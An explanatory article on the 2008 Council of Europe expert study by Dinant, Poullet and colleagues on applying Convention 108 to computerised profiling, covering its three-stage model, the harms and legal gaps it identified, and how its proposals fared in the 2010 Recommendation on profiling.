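# Yves Poullet and the 2008 Council of Europe study on profiling and Convention 108

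## What was the 2008 study, and how did it say profiling works?

Profiling, in data protection law, means using computers to sort people into categories from data about them, usually to decide how to treat each person. A bank profiles loan applicants when it scores them, and an advertiser profiles web users when it chooses which banner each will see. In *Application of Convention 108 to the profiling mechanism*, Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues (2008) examined whether Convention 108, a European treaty of 1981, could deal with profiling. The 34-page study, dated 11 January 2008 and subtitled "Some ideas for the future work of the consultative committee", became the starting point for a recommendation on profiling that the Council of Europe adopted in November 2010.

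### The commission and the authors

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It dates from 1949 and had 47 member states when the study appeared. The Council of Europe's *The protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing of personal data* (2010) describes the organisation's task as developing common democratic and legal principles based on the European Convention on Human Rights.

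Convention 108 is the Council's binding treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. It opened for signature on 28 January 1981 and came into force on 1 October 1985. By mid-2008, 40 states had ratified it. Article 5 requires anyone who processes personal data to obtain it fairly and lawfully, store it for specified and legitimate purposes, and hold no more than those purposes require. Data protection lawyers call the body that decides why and how to process data the "controller" and the person the data is about the "data subject".

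The treaty also set up a Consultative Committee, known as the T-PD, where the states party to the treaty are represented. Most of the delegates who met in Strasbourg in March 2008 came from justice ministries or national data protection authorities. The five researchers wrote their study for this committee.

Yves Poullet was then a law professor at the University of Namur, in French-speaking Belgium, and director of its computer and law research centre, the Centre de Recherche Informatique et Droit (CRID). According to *Yves Poullet, un homme à multiples facettes*, a tribute by Degrave, De Terwangne and colleagues (2018), the university's law faculty, economics faculty and computing institute launched the centre together in 1979, when hardly anyone else was studying information technology law. Poullet, its founder, ran it until 2010 and also spent twelve years as a member of Belgium's privacy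 commission. Jean-Marc Dinant supplied the computing expertise. The list of participants in the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2008), the French minutes of the March meeting, lists him as a computer expert to the same commission and a lecturer at Namur. The other three authors were the Belgian researchers Christophe Lazaro, Nathalie Lefever and Antoinette Rouvroy.

It is hard to say how much of the text Poullet wrote. According to the English minutes, the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2008), he and Dinant headed the team that presented the study, and the University of Namur's staff profile, *Yves Poullet*, lists the profiling report among his work for the Council. Neither document connects him with particular chapters, which are unsigned and nearly always use "we". One footnote in the pages on statistics has "my underlining", which suggests that a single person, who isn't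 identified, drafted that part. It seems safest to treat the argument as the joint work of five people, two of whom led it. It also shouldn't be read as the Council's position, because a notice on the cover explains that the experts are giving their personal opinion, and the committee that discussed the study took it only as a basis for its own later work.

### A definition, and two sorts of profiling

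Dinant and colleagues define profiling as a computerised method that mines data warehouses to place people in categories, so that decisions can be made about them individually. Each placement is only probable, so the method produces some errors even when used properly. Profiling differs from statistics, in their account, because it is used to make a decision about a particular person. A bank that studies repayment figures to set its annual lending budget is doing statistics, but it is profiling if it uses the same figures to decide what to tell the next applicant.

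The word "profiling" had an older use in police work. In the 1950s the psychiatrist James Brussel worked out a detailed personality for the American "mad bomber", and crime profilers have since tried to infer how offenders think from the traces they leave at the scene. Computerised profiling needs only a strong mathematical correlation between characteristics that a person shares with others and some behaviour that the profiler wants to predict or influence, so it requires no insight into the person's mind. Since the work consists of calculations on masses of records, a computer can do it with very little human help. The study also recalls that "profile" was originally an artist's term for a face seen from one side, and says that a computerised profile is likewise an image of a person and should not be mistaken for the person.

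The study then separates specific profiling from abstract profiling. Specific profiling builds up a picture of one person from data about that same person. Abstract profiling infers something about a person from patterns in data about other people. Digital television, one of the study's running examples, can involve both. When a viewer receives television through a telephone line, the decoder has to send a request for every change of channel, so the operator can record each one, and the resulting log is a specific profile of that viewer. If the operator then compares the log with a type of viewer derived from other subscribers' habits, and chooses a commercial to suit that type, the profiling is abstract. According to the study, the two usually mix in practice.

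The 2008 study focuses on abstract profiling because its authors see no legal difficulty in specific profiling, where a controller keeps a file on a known person and Convention 108 clearly applies. Abstract profiling is harder because some of its crucial operations use data about people whom nobody has identified or could identify.

### From the warehouse to the loan applicant

The study divides abstract profiling into three stages: data warehousing, data mining and inference. It illustrates them with the example of a bank and its bad payers.

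Data warehousing means storing observations. A bank, for example, lists the customers who pay badly and their characteristics, but leaves out their names. The data may be anonymous from the outset; if it is personal, the controller generally anonymises it during this stage. It may also come from other organisations. A marketing firm can buy the contents of supermarket shopping baskets without knowing who the shoppers were, and a finance ministry looking for tax evaders can use files that other ministries compiled for other purposes. To simplify the analysis, Dinant and colleagues assume that the stage always ends with an anonymous data set. They add that organisations rarely destroy data, whatever storage period they have declared to the authorities, because it "may come in useful". They cite no survey for this, though Poullet and Dinant may have seen some of it in their work for the Belgian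 privacy commission.

Data mining is the search for correlations in a data warehouse. Statistical software goes through the bank's records and finds a link between a long stay abroad and one or more missed repayments, even if nobody at the bank suspected that travel mattered. The study borrows a definition of data mining as exploration "with no preconceived ideas", and lists decision trees, association rules and neural networks among its tools. Some data mining is only descriptive, as when a supermarket learns which products people buy together and rearranges its shelves. The bank wants to predict. It can observe that a customer stayed abroad, and it uses that to guess, within a margin of error, whether the customer will repay. It does not learn why the link exists. The example is a little too simple, since a list of bad payers could never yield the correlation by itself. The warehouse has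 to hold data about all customers, including those who paid on time, so that the bank can see whether they travelled less.

Inference applies the mechanism to a particular person. The study does not extend its example of the bank's traveller this far, but its later pages on credit scoring suggest how this step would work. A customer applies for a loan, and her file shows eight months abroad. Scoring software weights her characteristics and adds them up. The bank lends automatically above a certain total and will very probably refuse her if her score is low. It now has new data about her that she never supplied and that her own conduct as a borrower may contradict. Dinant and colleagues write that such new data "are in fact those of the category to which he or she belongs".

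At this last stage, the controller must be able to single out a person. One English sentence in the study is unclear on this point because it refers to an individual "identified in general terms". The French wording in Dinant, Lazaro and colleagues (2008), in *L'application de la Convention 108 au mécanisme de profilage*, is "généralement identifié", which more naturally means "usually identified". The timing of this stage can vary. A television operator can match a viewer to a profile and change the advertisement immediately, whereas a tax office might first settle on its profile of an evader and then look for citizens who fit it.

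The 2008 study argues against reserving the word "profiling" for inference alone, as many people do. The effects reach a particular person only at the end, but the mechanism starts with the data warehouse, or even earlier, when a device observes an individual.

### A probability about a group

The bank's inference about its traveller is a probability it has calculated for a group. The study illustrates this with an invented shopper. In this example, 80% of the men who pay by credit card, shop on Saturdays from four in the afternoon, and buy dietary products and wine of a certain price are ideal targets for short breaks in luxury hotels on paradise islands. Of the professionals among them, 85% dodge direct taxes.

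A man who fits the description may have told nobody anything about holidays or taxes. The 80% figure describes men who shop as he does, and it gives a tour operator good reason to send him a brochure. One in five of the men who receive it will have no use for it, and the pattern doesn't show whether he is one of them. A tax inspector who relied on the same pattern would suspect 15 honest professionals in every hundred. The tour operator and the inspector have the same data, but what each treats as important about the man depends on what each intends to do.

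These percentages are also generous. A correlation can be useful to a lender even when most of the people it flags would repay on time. Suppose that 3% of a bank's customers miss repayments, compared with 9% of those who have returned from a long stay abroad (these figures are not from the study). The travellers are three times as risky as the average customer, but 91% of them pay on time. The problem is greatest with the Automated Targeting System, another of the study's running examples, which the United States developed to estimate the probability that a person is a terrorist. Because very few people are terrorists, even a very good predictor will mostly flag innocent people.

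### Personal, coded and anonymous data

The form in which the warehouse stores observations affects how easily anyone can trace them back to a person. Dinant and colleagues distinguish personal, coded and anonymous data, and explain the difference with a department store receipt.

A store receipt holds personal data if it shows a customer number or the number of a loyalty card in the shopper's name, because the store's own files link that number to a customer. If the receipt shows only the number of the bank account used to pay, the data are coded, because the store cannot identify the shopper from that number but the bank, a third party, has the key. (The French text by Dinant and colleagues has a bank card number instead, which is more likely to appear on a receipt.) If the receipt shows only the goods, the date and a fairly broad span of time, the data are anonymous.

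Anonymous data, in this sense, contain no identifier at all, so that someone comparing two records of the same person with the best techniques available cannot be reasonably certain that they belong together. A year's worth of receipts under one random number would not be anonymous, even if nobody ever found out who the shopper was. The condition about time presumably has the same purpose, since a receipt showing the exact second of purchase would be easy to match with other records from the shop.

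Google's advertising shows how a small change can move data from one class to another. Through its advertising boxes on other companies' sites, Google could follow a user from page to page by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The study calls this coded data, because the user's access provider can say who held the address at the time. If Google also puts a lasting cookie containing a globally unique number on the user's disk, the study treats this as identification by a personal number. The study is less consistent about television. It calls a set's IP address personal data outright, because the address distinguishes that set from all others. It also denies that anyone can be anonymous when using a device with a unique address. Some large companies disputed this in law.

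The lipstick tester is the study's best example of data that look anonymous but do not stay that way. A shop sets out tubes of lipstick for customers to try in front of a mirror. Each tube has an RFID tag, a small chip that can be read by radio. A camera films the customer's lips while the system records which lipstick is in use. The shop keeps and analyses the pictures, which show only lips and so are usually not enough to identify anyone. But each tag also holds a unique serial number. When a customer takes the tube to the till, the shop reads the number again and can link the sale to the matching footage. Software trained to tell men from women, or lighter skin from darker, could then add a sex and an ethnic origin to the customer's record. The authors suggest that it might even add a sexual preference if the person trying the lipstick were a man, a guess that could very easily be wrong.

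The example works only if the customer buys the exact tube they tried on and leaves some trace at the till, such as a loyalty card or a bank card. The authors don't state these conditions. If the customer paid cash and used no card, the shop could connect the film to a basket of goods but not to a person. When both conditions are met, the reasoning holds. No single record in the shop identifies the customer, but the shop can link two records because the same number appears in both.

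The study divides profiling into three stages, one more than its main predecessor. In a 2001 article on automated profiling, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave had divided the process into profile generation, which is inferring a profile, and profile application, which is treating people according to it. His definition was wider in one respect, since it covered companies and other collective entities as well as individuals. Dinant and colleagues quote it with approval but object that he does not distinguish mining from warehousing. They say only that the distinction is useful, so readers have to infer the reason from the rest of their text. During warehousing, before any mining begins, somebody decides what to observe, how long to keep it, and whether to remove the identifiers or replace them with a code, perhaps with the help of a third party. In the lipstick shop example, the serial number is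 already stored before any analyst looks for a correlation. Bygrave's profile generation could include all of this, so the disagreement is largely one of emphasis. Still, a lawyer who starts with the inferring of a profile starts after somebody else has decided how anonymous the data set is.

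## What harms did the study expect, and why did it think the law missed them?

Dinant and colleagues thought the danger of profiling began while organisations were still storing and mining data, and that the law covered those stages least.

### The harms

A profile can lead to someone being refused a job, a loan or a home. The authors write that the United States government "appears always to check" the Automated Targeting System score of anyone who might join the federal workforce, though they give no source. Less severely, a business that can rank its customers can charge some of them more or withhold an offer from them. The authors expected firms to do so systematically because profiling is fast and cheap. They objected above all to basing such treatment on a forecast drawn from the past behaviour of strangers.

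Some forecasts based on profiles will be wrong. According to the study, profilers regard the error rate as minimal, but people who are wrongly profiled still suffer unjustified decisions. The problem is worse when they have to deal with a website, because a machine cannot apply common sense.

Profiling can also reveal what people have kept private. Data mining might show that certain baskets of goods are associated with a certain race, or with what the study calls "sexual deviance", and a shop could then infer either from a customer's groceries. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, forbids the automatic processing of data on racial origin, political opinions, beliefs, health or sexual life unless national law provides appropriate safeguards. The shop would never have asked for such data, but would have inferred it from purchases that look innocuous individually.

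The remaining harms concern a person's standing more than any particular loss. People who do not know that a profile exists, or how it works, cannot control or even understand the image a computer holds of them, a situation the authors call "Kafkaesque". They count the reduction of a person to a profile among the most acute dangers. In banking, for instance, they note that customer segments could carry unflattering labels, such as a liking for material goods, and that a score permanently visible on a customer's file could stigmatise the customer in the eyes of every employee who opens it.

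The study supports these claims with examples. It contains no count of people refused credit or work, no error rate for any real scoring system, and no comparison with the mistakes that bank managers and officials make unaided. The comparison matters because one defence of profiling is that it treats people more consistently than humans do. The study quotes a data mining textbook that praises the technique for limiting human subjectivity, but only in a footnote, as a sign of how readily people defer to machines.

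### A good score and its refusals

A hypothetical example, not taken from the study, shows how wrong classification can affect loan applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default. Based on applicants' scores, the bank refuses 400 of those 500, but also 950 of the 9,500 who would repay.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
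| Accepted | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| All applicants | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the bank had lent to everybody, 5% of its borrowers would have defaulted. With the score, only about 1.2% will, but about 70% of the people the bank refused would have repaid. The bank also makes 1,050 mistakes with the score (950 wrong refusals and 100 bad loans), compared with 500 bad loans without it. The score is still worth using if a default costs the bank more than about 2.4 times what a good loan earns, because the bank gives up 950 good loans to avoid 400 defaults.

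The bank will not find out about the 950 either, because it never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and the applicant has no loan to prove it with. An assurance that the error rate is minimal is therefore hard to check, and it is of little use to a refused applicant unless it also covers how many of the refusals were mistaken.

### Anonymous data

Convention 108 applies only to personal data. A controller can therefore store and mine anonymous records, such as video images of unrecognisable people or the contents of a grocery basket bought with cash, without having any duties under the treaty. Dinant and colleagues maintain that nobody can reasonably deny that the treaty applies once the controller applies the result to somebody, even if the whole mechanism was built from anonymous data.

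The authors argue that other law still protects people who cannot be identified. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life, whether or not a person is identifiable. In their view, systematically recording what people do invades their privacy even if they are anonymous. They call this self-evident to data protection specialists but cite no judgment that applies Article 8 in this way.

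Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a weak substitute for specific rules. A complaint to the court in Strasbourg has to be against a state, so a shopper who objected to a supermarket's data warehouse would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them. The Council of Europe had itself found Article 8 too general for the purpose. Its *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) advised against relying on the human rights convention alone, partly because countries outside the Council could not join it. Its later *Explanatory Memorandum Recommendation No.R (97) 18 of the Committee of Ministers* (1997), on statistics, notes that effective protection of privacy had turned out to need "more specific and systematic development".

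They also answer that much supposedly anonymous data fails their strict test, because a lasting identifier recurs from record to record. In support of the test, they cite Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist in Dresden, who defined people as anonymous when nobody can single them out within a set of people. They imagine a television operator that sells viewing records with IP addresses but no names. A buyer who also acquired web browsing records could match the two by address and time, and learn what a household watched and read online. The industry defined personal information more narrowly. Microsoft said in its privacy policy that the unique number Windows assigned to each computer contained no personal information, and the advertising company DoubleClick denied collecting anything that identified people, "such as your name, address, phone number or e-mail address".

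If the study is right about identifiers, it overstates the gap in Convention 108. Loyalty cards, cookies and IP addresses would all bring a data warehouse within the treaty, leaving mainly cash purchases and blurred faces outside it. It is doubtful that even the bank's nameless list of customers would fall outside, because the bank still has its original files, and an exact balance or the date of a missed payment could be enough to match a row to a customer. A firm that mines its own records would therefore seldom end up with the anonymous data set that the study assumes warehousing produces. The treaty also counts altering and erasing personal data as processing, so its rules already apply to the bank while it strips out the names.

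But it isn't clear that Convention 108 supports such a strict view. The Council of Europe's 1981 report, which is not a binding interpretation, says an "identifiable" person is one who can be "easily identified", which excludes people who could be identified only by very sophisticated methods. The Council's 1997 commentary treats data as anonymous if identification would take unreasonable effort, though it accepts that effort considered unreasonable now may become reasonable later. Both standards depend on how hard it is to discover who someone is, whereas Dinant and colleagues focus on whether two records can be matched. A cookie number that nobody could trace to a name might therefore be anonymous by the Council's standard but not by theirs. They had firmer support in EU law, since the definition of personal data reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *EU Council Directive 1995/46/EC* expressly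 mentions identification by means of a number. The gap depended a good deal on which definition a national authority or court adopted, and large companies had an interest in the looser one.

The correlation itself falls outside the treaty under either definition, because a statistical link between long stays abroad and missed repayments is not information about any identifiable person. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, similarly found after inspecting a regional agricultural bank in the Dordogne in 1992 that customer segments became personal data only when the bank attached them to a customer. A borrower could ask to see the segment on their file, but not necessarily the rule used to assign it.

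### Decisions made by machine

Article 8 of Convention 108 allows people to find out whether a file on them exists, obtain the data in intelligible form, and have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased. It does not mention automated decisions. Dinant and colleagues find this omission strange. The drafters had a precedent in a French law of 1978, which barred public and private bodies from basing a decision about someone's conduct solely on automatic processing that described the person's "profile or personality". Bygrave (2000) traces rules on automated decisions to that law in *Minding the machine*, the article the study relies on for this part of its argument.

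The European Union adopted a rule of this kind in Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995). The European Commission had worried that organisations would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no influence over the result. It also feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's answer because it looked objective. Article 15 gave everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions, provided that four conditions were all met:

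- someone had taken a decision;
- the decision had legal effects for the person or significantly affected them;
- it rested solely on automated data processing;
- the processing was intended to evaluate certain personal aspects of the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or performance at work.

If any one of the conditions was not met, the right did not apply. Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards that common practices of the time could easily topple.

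The study's main concern is the word "significantly". It leaves open whether an effect can be significant regardless of how the person sees it, and whether it has to be material or financial. Following Bygrave, it concludes that the effect must be adverse, but that this alone is not enough. Sending a brochure to people selected by a computer would probably not qualify, but a website charging one visitor more than others, or refusing to sell to them, might. Bygrave goes further than the study and suggests that feeling insulted at being judged by a machine could be significant in some circumstances, if enough other people would think that reaction reasonable.

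The word "solely" offered an easier way to avoid Article 15. Read literally, it would cover almost no decisions, because people write the software. Bygrave therefore takes it to mean that nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes a decision. The bank would still fall under Article 15 if an employee merely signed off the score, but not if the employee really considered it, even if they nearly always agreed with it.

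Article 15 did have one advantage for dealing with abstract profiling, because it refers to "data" without adding "personal". It could therefore apply to a decision even when the profile behind it came from anonymous records. A related provision, Article 12, entitled people to know the logic of such decisions, a right that Convention 108 did not give them.

The main exception allowed a decision made in the course of a contract if it granted the person's request, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their case. Bygrave quotes the Commission's comment on a 1992 draft that a bank could accept applicants on their credit score alone but ought to protect those with a negative score, for instance by having a "flesh and blood" employee study the case. In the loan example, staff would have to look at 1,350 files rather than 10,000, and might approve some of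 the 950 good payers among them. They would not have to change the score, since in Bygrave's reading a successful objection only requires the controller to review the criteria critically.

Protection also depended on people knowing that there was something to object to. States could implement Article 15 merely by letting people exercise the right, and the decisions could then continue until somebody complained. Belgium, the authors' own country, had made it a prohibition. Researchers at FIDIS, an EU-funded project on identity in the information society, looked for case law on the article and found none. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later replaced Article 15, and *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) compares the two.

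### Statistics and the exemption profiling could not use

A company might try to avoid these difficulties by describing its data mining as statistics, for which the Council of Europe had relaxed several rules. Convention 108 let states restrict people's rights of access and correction when files were used for statistics and there was obviously no risk to privacy. Recommendation No. R (97) 18, a non-binding text of 1997, added that statisticians could reuse data collected for other purposes if there were safeguards against using the data to make decisions about the people concerned.

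The Council of Europe's commentary on the recommendation explains this leniency by the purpose of statistics. They describe a population, and may guide a law or a vaccination campaign, but must never lead to a decision about a particular individual. The commentary concludes that statistics as such do not harm the people in the files, so there is no need to weigh those people's interests against the statisticians'. It even lifts the duty of accuracy. A statistician may fill in a missing answer with an assumed one, because a wrong guess harms no one once it is added into a total. A wrong guess in an applicant's credit file could lead a lender to refuse the loan.

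Dinant and colleagues accept that some data mining, such as a supermarket's study of which products sell together, fits the 1997 rules on statistics. But because profiling ends in decisions about individuals, they think it should be subject to all the restrictions that apply to statistics, and more, without the privileges that statistics receive.

The study does not address a possible loophole in the recommendation. One principle forbids using statistical data to take a decision "in respect of the data subject", meaning the person who supplied the data. In abstract profiling, the data usually come from some people and are used to make decisions about others. A bank could say that it had used its old customers' records only against new applicants, never against those customers. The recommendation's definition of statistical purposes seems to close this loophole, because it excludes decisions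 about any "particular individual". The study quotes both phrases and treats them as equivalent.

### Naming a purpose in advance

If a data warehouse does hold personal data, Article 5 of Convention 108 requires that the data be stored for specified purposes and not used in ways incompatible with them. The Council of Europe's 1981 report concludes that nobody should be allowed to store data for undefined purposes. Data mining is hard to reconcile with this, because it looks for patterns that nobody has thought of. A bank records card transactions in order to make payments, and may later mine them for an unrelated purpose. The study quotes Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, who wrote in 1998 that fixing a purpose at the start and keeping to it was "the antithesis of a data mining exercise".

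This seems overstated, at least for profiling. As the study later observes, profiling is never a goal in itself. It serves a specific decision, such as whether to refuse a service, what price to set or whom to contact. A bank can announce that it will mine its records to decide who gets a loan, but it can't say in advance which records will prove useful. Profiling is therefore harder to reconcile with another part of Article 5, which requires data to be relevant and not excessive for their purpose. The study has good examples from French banking, where the CNIL had warned about customer segmentation that drew on card payments abroad, life insurance, transfers to rival banks, and the whole household's balance instead of the account holder's. Any of these might predict default, so a bank that wants to test them all has a reason to keep all its records.

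Statisticians also cannot always specify their results in advance, as the Council of Europe's 1997 commentary acknowledges. It cites population censuses, which gather general-purpose data for perhaps ten years of later use. The commentary allows statisticians some latitude, on the understanding that the data will not be used to make decisions about individuals.

### The Swiss "personality profile"

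Dinant and colleagues turned to Switzerland for a national model. Its data protection law was the only one they knew of that dealt explicitly with profiling, although the French law of 1978 used the word. The Swiss law defined a "personality profile" as a collection of data that allows an assessment of the essential features of an individual's personality, and gave it nearly the same status as sensitive data. Public bodies generally needed a formal law before they could process such profiles. Dinant and colleagues took this to rule out profiling by the tax authorities, who had other means of checking returns, but to allow it for finding terrorist suspects at airports.

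Private lenders faced a stricter rule than the authors expected. Checking a person's credit could justify an intrusion on their personality, but not if the check involved a personality profile. This rule apparently prohibited credit scores based on customer types. The prohibition may not have been complete, since consent was a separate justification and a bank can ask every applicant for it.

The authors' main doubt about the Swiss definition concerned the phrase "essential features", and they invented their Saturday shopper to illustrate it. A taste for luxury holidays is not obviously an essential part of anyone's personality, and neither is tax evasion. They suggest judging whether a feature is essential by what the profiler intends to do. Almost any useful profile would then qualify, including a credit score. If the phrase were read more narrowly, the definition would suit a detailed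 file about one person better than a prediction drawn from other people's records.

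## What did the authors propose, and how much of it reached the 2010 Recommendation?

Dinant and colleagues recommended rules for the whole process of profiling, beginning with the data warehouse, rather than copying the Swiss "personality profile". In November 2010 the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation built on their three stages of profiling, but its drafters softened or left out most of the proposals that went beyond existing European law.

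### The proposals

Above all, the authors asked the Council of Europe for a recommendation on profiling. The Council already had one on statistics, and the authors considered profiling the greater threat. They also worried that companies handling data about unidentified people thought no privacy law applied to them. The Council could use a recommendation to remind these companies of the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

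Dinant and colleagues suggested an additional protocol to Convention 108 to give individuals new rights. Unlike a recommendation, a protocol would bind the states that ratified it. They wanted it to go further than Article 15 of the EU's 1995 directive, which covered only decisions with legal or significant effects. They said anyone profiled by a computer should be able to learn of the profiling and its logic, and to challenge it. A shopper classed by a store as a likely buyer of luxury holidays could then ask why, even if the only result was a brochure. They added the qualifier "at least in certain cases" but did not specify which cases.

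The study also proposed giving people "a right of redress via a non-automated channel" against automatic profiling decisions, particularly when a fundamental right was at stake. It did not describe the channel, but a bank employee with the power to reconsider a refused loan would presumably qualify.

The authors' most ambitious proposal was to apply lawfulness, transparency and proportionality from the data warehousing stage onwards, even to data that were not personal. They also wanted to ban the warehousing of sensitive data and any mining for correlations between consumer profiles and traits such as race. They based this ban on the security duties in Article 7 of Convention 108, which is a weak basis because that article is about protecting personal data from loss and unauthorised access. A strict ban could also backfire, because a bank has to compare credit scores with ethnic origin to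 check whether its scoring disadvantages an ethnic minority. Transparency is difficult when data are not personal, because a shop cannot write to customers it cannot identify, although it could put up a notice.

### From the committee to the ministers

The Consultative Committee discussed the study in March 2008 and supported a recommendation. According to the Council of Europe's French minutes, everyone agreed that it should cover the last stage, inference. Some members doubted whether it could also cover warehousing and mining. They argued that Convention 108 did not apply to the mining of fully anonymous data, and that the 1997 recommendation on statistics already dealt with both stages.

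The experts replied that data mining leads into the profiling of individuals with no clear line between them, so it would be difficult to regulate only the last stage. They added that the 1997 recommendation offered no protection against profiling, because it rested on the assumption that nobody would use statistics to make decisions about individuals. They argued that if the Council had thought statistics worth regulating, it had even more reason to regulate profiling, which was riskier and had few rules.

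The argument from statistics is the better of the two, because it is easy to tell when a bank applies its pattern to a loan applicant. The committee decided to examine the whole process, at least as preparatory work.

The Consultative Committee represented only the parties to Convention 108, so it could not address a recommendation to every member state. Only the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, could do that. On 13 March 2009 it instructed its European Committee on Legal Co-operation to prepare a text with the Consultative Committee.

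In July 2009 the European Commission claimed in *Council of Europe Recommendation on the Protection of Individuals* (2009) that the European Community had exclusive competence over the subject, because four directives already governed it. The Commission intended to negotiate for the Community and expected EU states to support its position. It wanted the definitions, the rules on automated decisions and the rights of data subjects to be compatible with EU law, and it wanted EU states to remain free to apply EU rules among themselves.

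The adopted text has no clause reserving that freedom, but parts of it follow the 1995 directive so closely that such a clause was hardly necessary. The Commission's intervention may not explain the similarity, since most of the Council's members already applied the directive and the study had used it as a model.

The committee revised the draft at a meeting on 2–4 September 2009. The resulting text, dated 2 October, is in the Council of Europe's *Projet de recommandation sur la protection des personnes* (2009), and companies had until the end of October to comment. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Draft recommendation on online profiling in the private sector* (2009), the International Chamber of Commerce, an observer on the committee, had been pressing for more input from business. Hunton Andrews Kurth, the law firm behind the blog, reported in *Council of Europe Issues Recommendation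 on the Protection of Individuals* that the Chamber was "quite critical" of the adopted text. The firm could not tell how far the consultation had changed that text.

The market research trade association Esomar feared that a broad definition of profiling would cover ordinary research. According to Research Live's *Draft profiling restrictions no risk to research, says Esomar*, the Council of Europe assured Esomar that the draft did not cover sampling or statistical surveys. The study had drawn the same line between statistics and profiling.

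The Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2010. The United Kingdom's representative reserved her government's right to comply or not. Recommendations do not bind governments, so the reservation was mainly a political signal.

### The definition of profiling

The 2010 Recommendation defines a "profile" as a set of data that characterises a category of individuals and is meant to be applied to an individual. "Profiling" is the automatic technique of applying a profile to someone, particularly to make decisions about them or to predict their preferences, behaviour or attitudes. This definition fits the study's concept of abstract profiling.

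The Recommendation also limits the word "profiling" to inference, which the study had argued against. The drafters brought back warehousing and mining in the explanatory memorandum, where they describe all three stages in nearly the study's words and call the study "the expert report on which this recommendation is based". They reason that all three stages must count as processing personal data because they are inseparable. Their example is a car insurer that sets premiums according to thefts in the customer's neighbourhood. They say the insurer should use recent figures, even if the theft records are completely anonymous, because old ones could produce a wrong premium for a particular driver.

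Critics had objected that this went beyond Convention 108. The drafters answered that they meant to cover anonymous data "even if only incidentally", because its content could reappear in an identifiable person's profile. But the Recommendation itself recommends that governments apply its principles to personal data. Under the memorandum, supervisors also need not check the accuracy of anonymous data. A government that copied the principles into law without the memorandum's reasoning would therefore leave most mining of anonymous records unregulated.

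The memorandum does not count selecting people on known facts as profiling. A bank that picks out customers who earn over 10,000 euros a month and own at least 1 million is only looking up facts, even if its staff speak of a "rich customer profile". It does no statistical extrapolation, so there is no margin of error.

This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the bank concludes from the facts. If the bank offers these customers an investment service because they are rich, it has inferred nothing, but if it offers them cheap loans because data mining has shown that people with such incomes usually repay, it has made a prediction that will be wrong for some of them. The database query is the same in both cases, and Convention 108 protects the customers' data in both, but only the prediction should trigger the additional rules on profiling.

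The Council of Europe's press release (2010) described profiling less precisely, as "observing, collecting and matching people's personal data online". This description leaves out both the group and the inference, and would fit a file on a single person.

The memorandum also credits the study with two points that are hard to find in the published final version. One concerns "web bugs", invisible elements on a web page that notify another company of a visit. The study never uses the term, but it discusses cookies and the "invisible hyperlinks" through which Google could follow users, which amounts to much the same thing.

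The other attribution is more doubtful. The drafters cite the study for the idea that a controller should process data from only one "sphere" of a person's private life, so that a banker assessing a client's credit ignores the client's social relationships. The study contains no such rule. The closest passages are its discussion of linking files compiled for different purposes and its citation of the French data protection authority's warning that a bank should not segment customers by aspects of their private lives that it had no right to know. The drafters may have been thinking of an earlier version or of the experts' presentation to the committee. The drafters use the idea to justify Principle 3.8, which restricts software that secretly monitors how people use their computers.

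### How the principles compare with the proposals

The table compares the study's main proposals with the 2010 Recommendation. The numbers refer to its principles and sections.

| Proposal in the study | 2010 Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about profiling | Controllers should do so even if no significant decision follows (4.1), with exceptions (4.5) | Largely adopted |
| Explain the logic to anyone profiled | On request, at least for automated decisions (5.1) | Weaker |
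| Let people challenge the profiling itself | They may object, but usually need compelling grounds (5.3) | Partly adopted |
| Redress through a non-automated channel | No general right to human review (5.5) | Mostly missing |
| Lawfulness, transparency and proportionality from the start, even for non-personal data | Conditions for personal data (3.1–3.4); anonymous data mainly in the memorandum | Weaker |
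| No mining for links between sensitive traits and consumer profiles | Restrictions on sensitive personal data (3.11) | Weaker |
| Additional protocol to Convention 108 | None | Not adopted |

Principle 3.4 lists the grounds on which a controller may process personal data for profiling, including a specific law, consent, a contract, a public task and the controller's "legitimate interests", unless the person's fundamental rights override those interests. Dinant and colleagues had doubted that legitimate interests were enough for private companies. They asked whether there should at least be a procedure to establish that the company's interests clearly outweighed the individual's. The Recommendation contains no such procedure. The memorandum merely advises asking whether the purpose, such as marketing, is legitimate, and then whether profiling is a legitimate way to pursue it. Principle 9.2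 allows but does not oblige states to require controllers to notify a supervisory authority in advance or submit risky profiling for prior checking.

The Recommendation's rules on informing people are close to what the study proposed. Controllers should tell people that their data will be used for profiling, for what purposes, and which categories of data will be used. They may omit this if it would take disproportionate effort, provided that there are appropriate safeguards. The final text extends this exemption to controllers who collected data for another reason and later used them for profiling, which the Council of Europe's *Draft recommendation on the protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing*, dated 31 August 2010, did not. A bank that decides to use years of old card payments for profiling can therefore more easily argue that contacting all the customers would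 be too much work.

The right to an explanation also became narrower in those last months. In the August draft, people could ask about the "significance and envisaged consequences" of their profile, unless the law prohibited it. The drafters removed this right from Principle 5.1, though the memorandum still calls such information essential. They seem not to have fully updated the memorandum, because it also refers to a Principle 2.3 that no longer exists. Principle 5.1 keeps only a right to know the logic of the profiling "at least in the case of an automated decision", which is almost the wording of the 1995 directive. The memorandum encourages states to go further, but allows companies to protect trade secrets.

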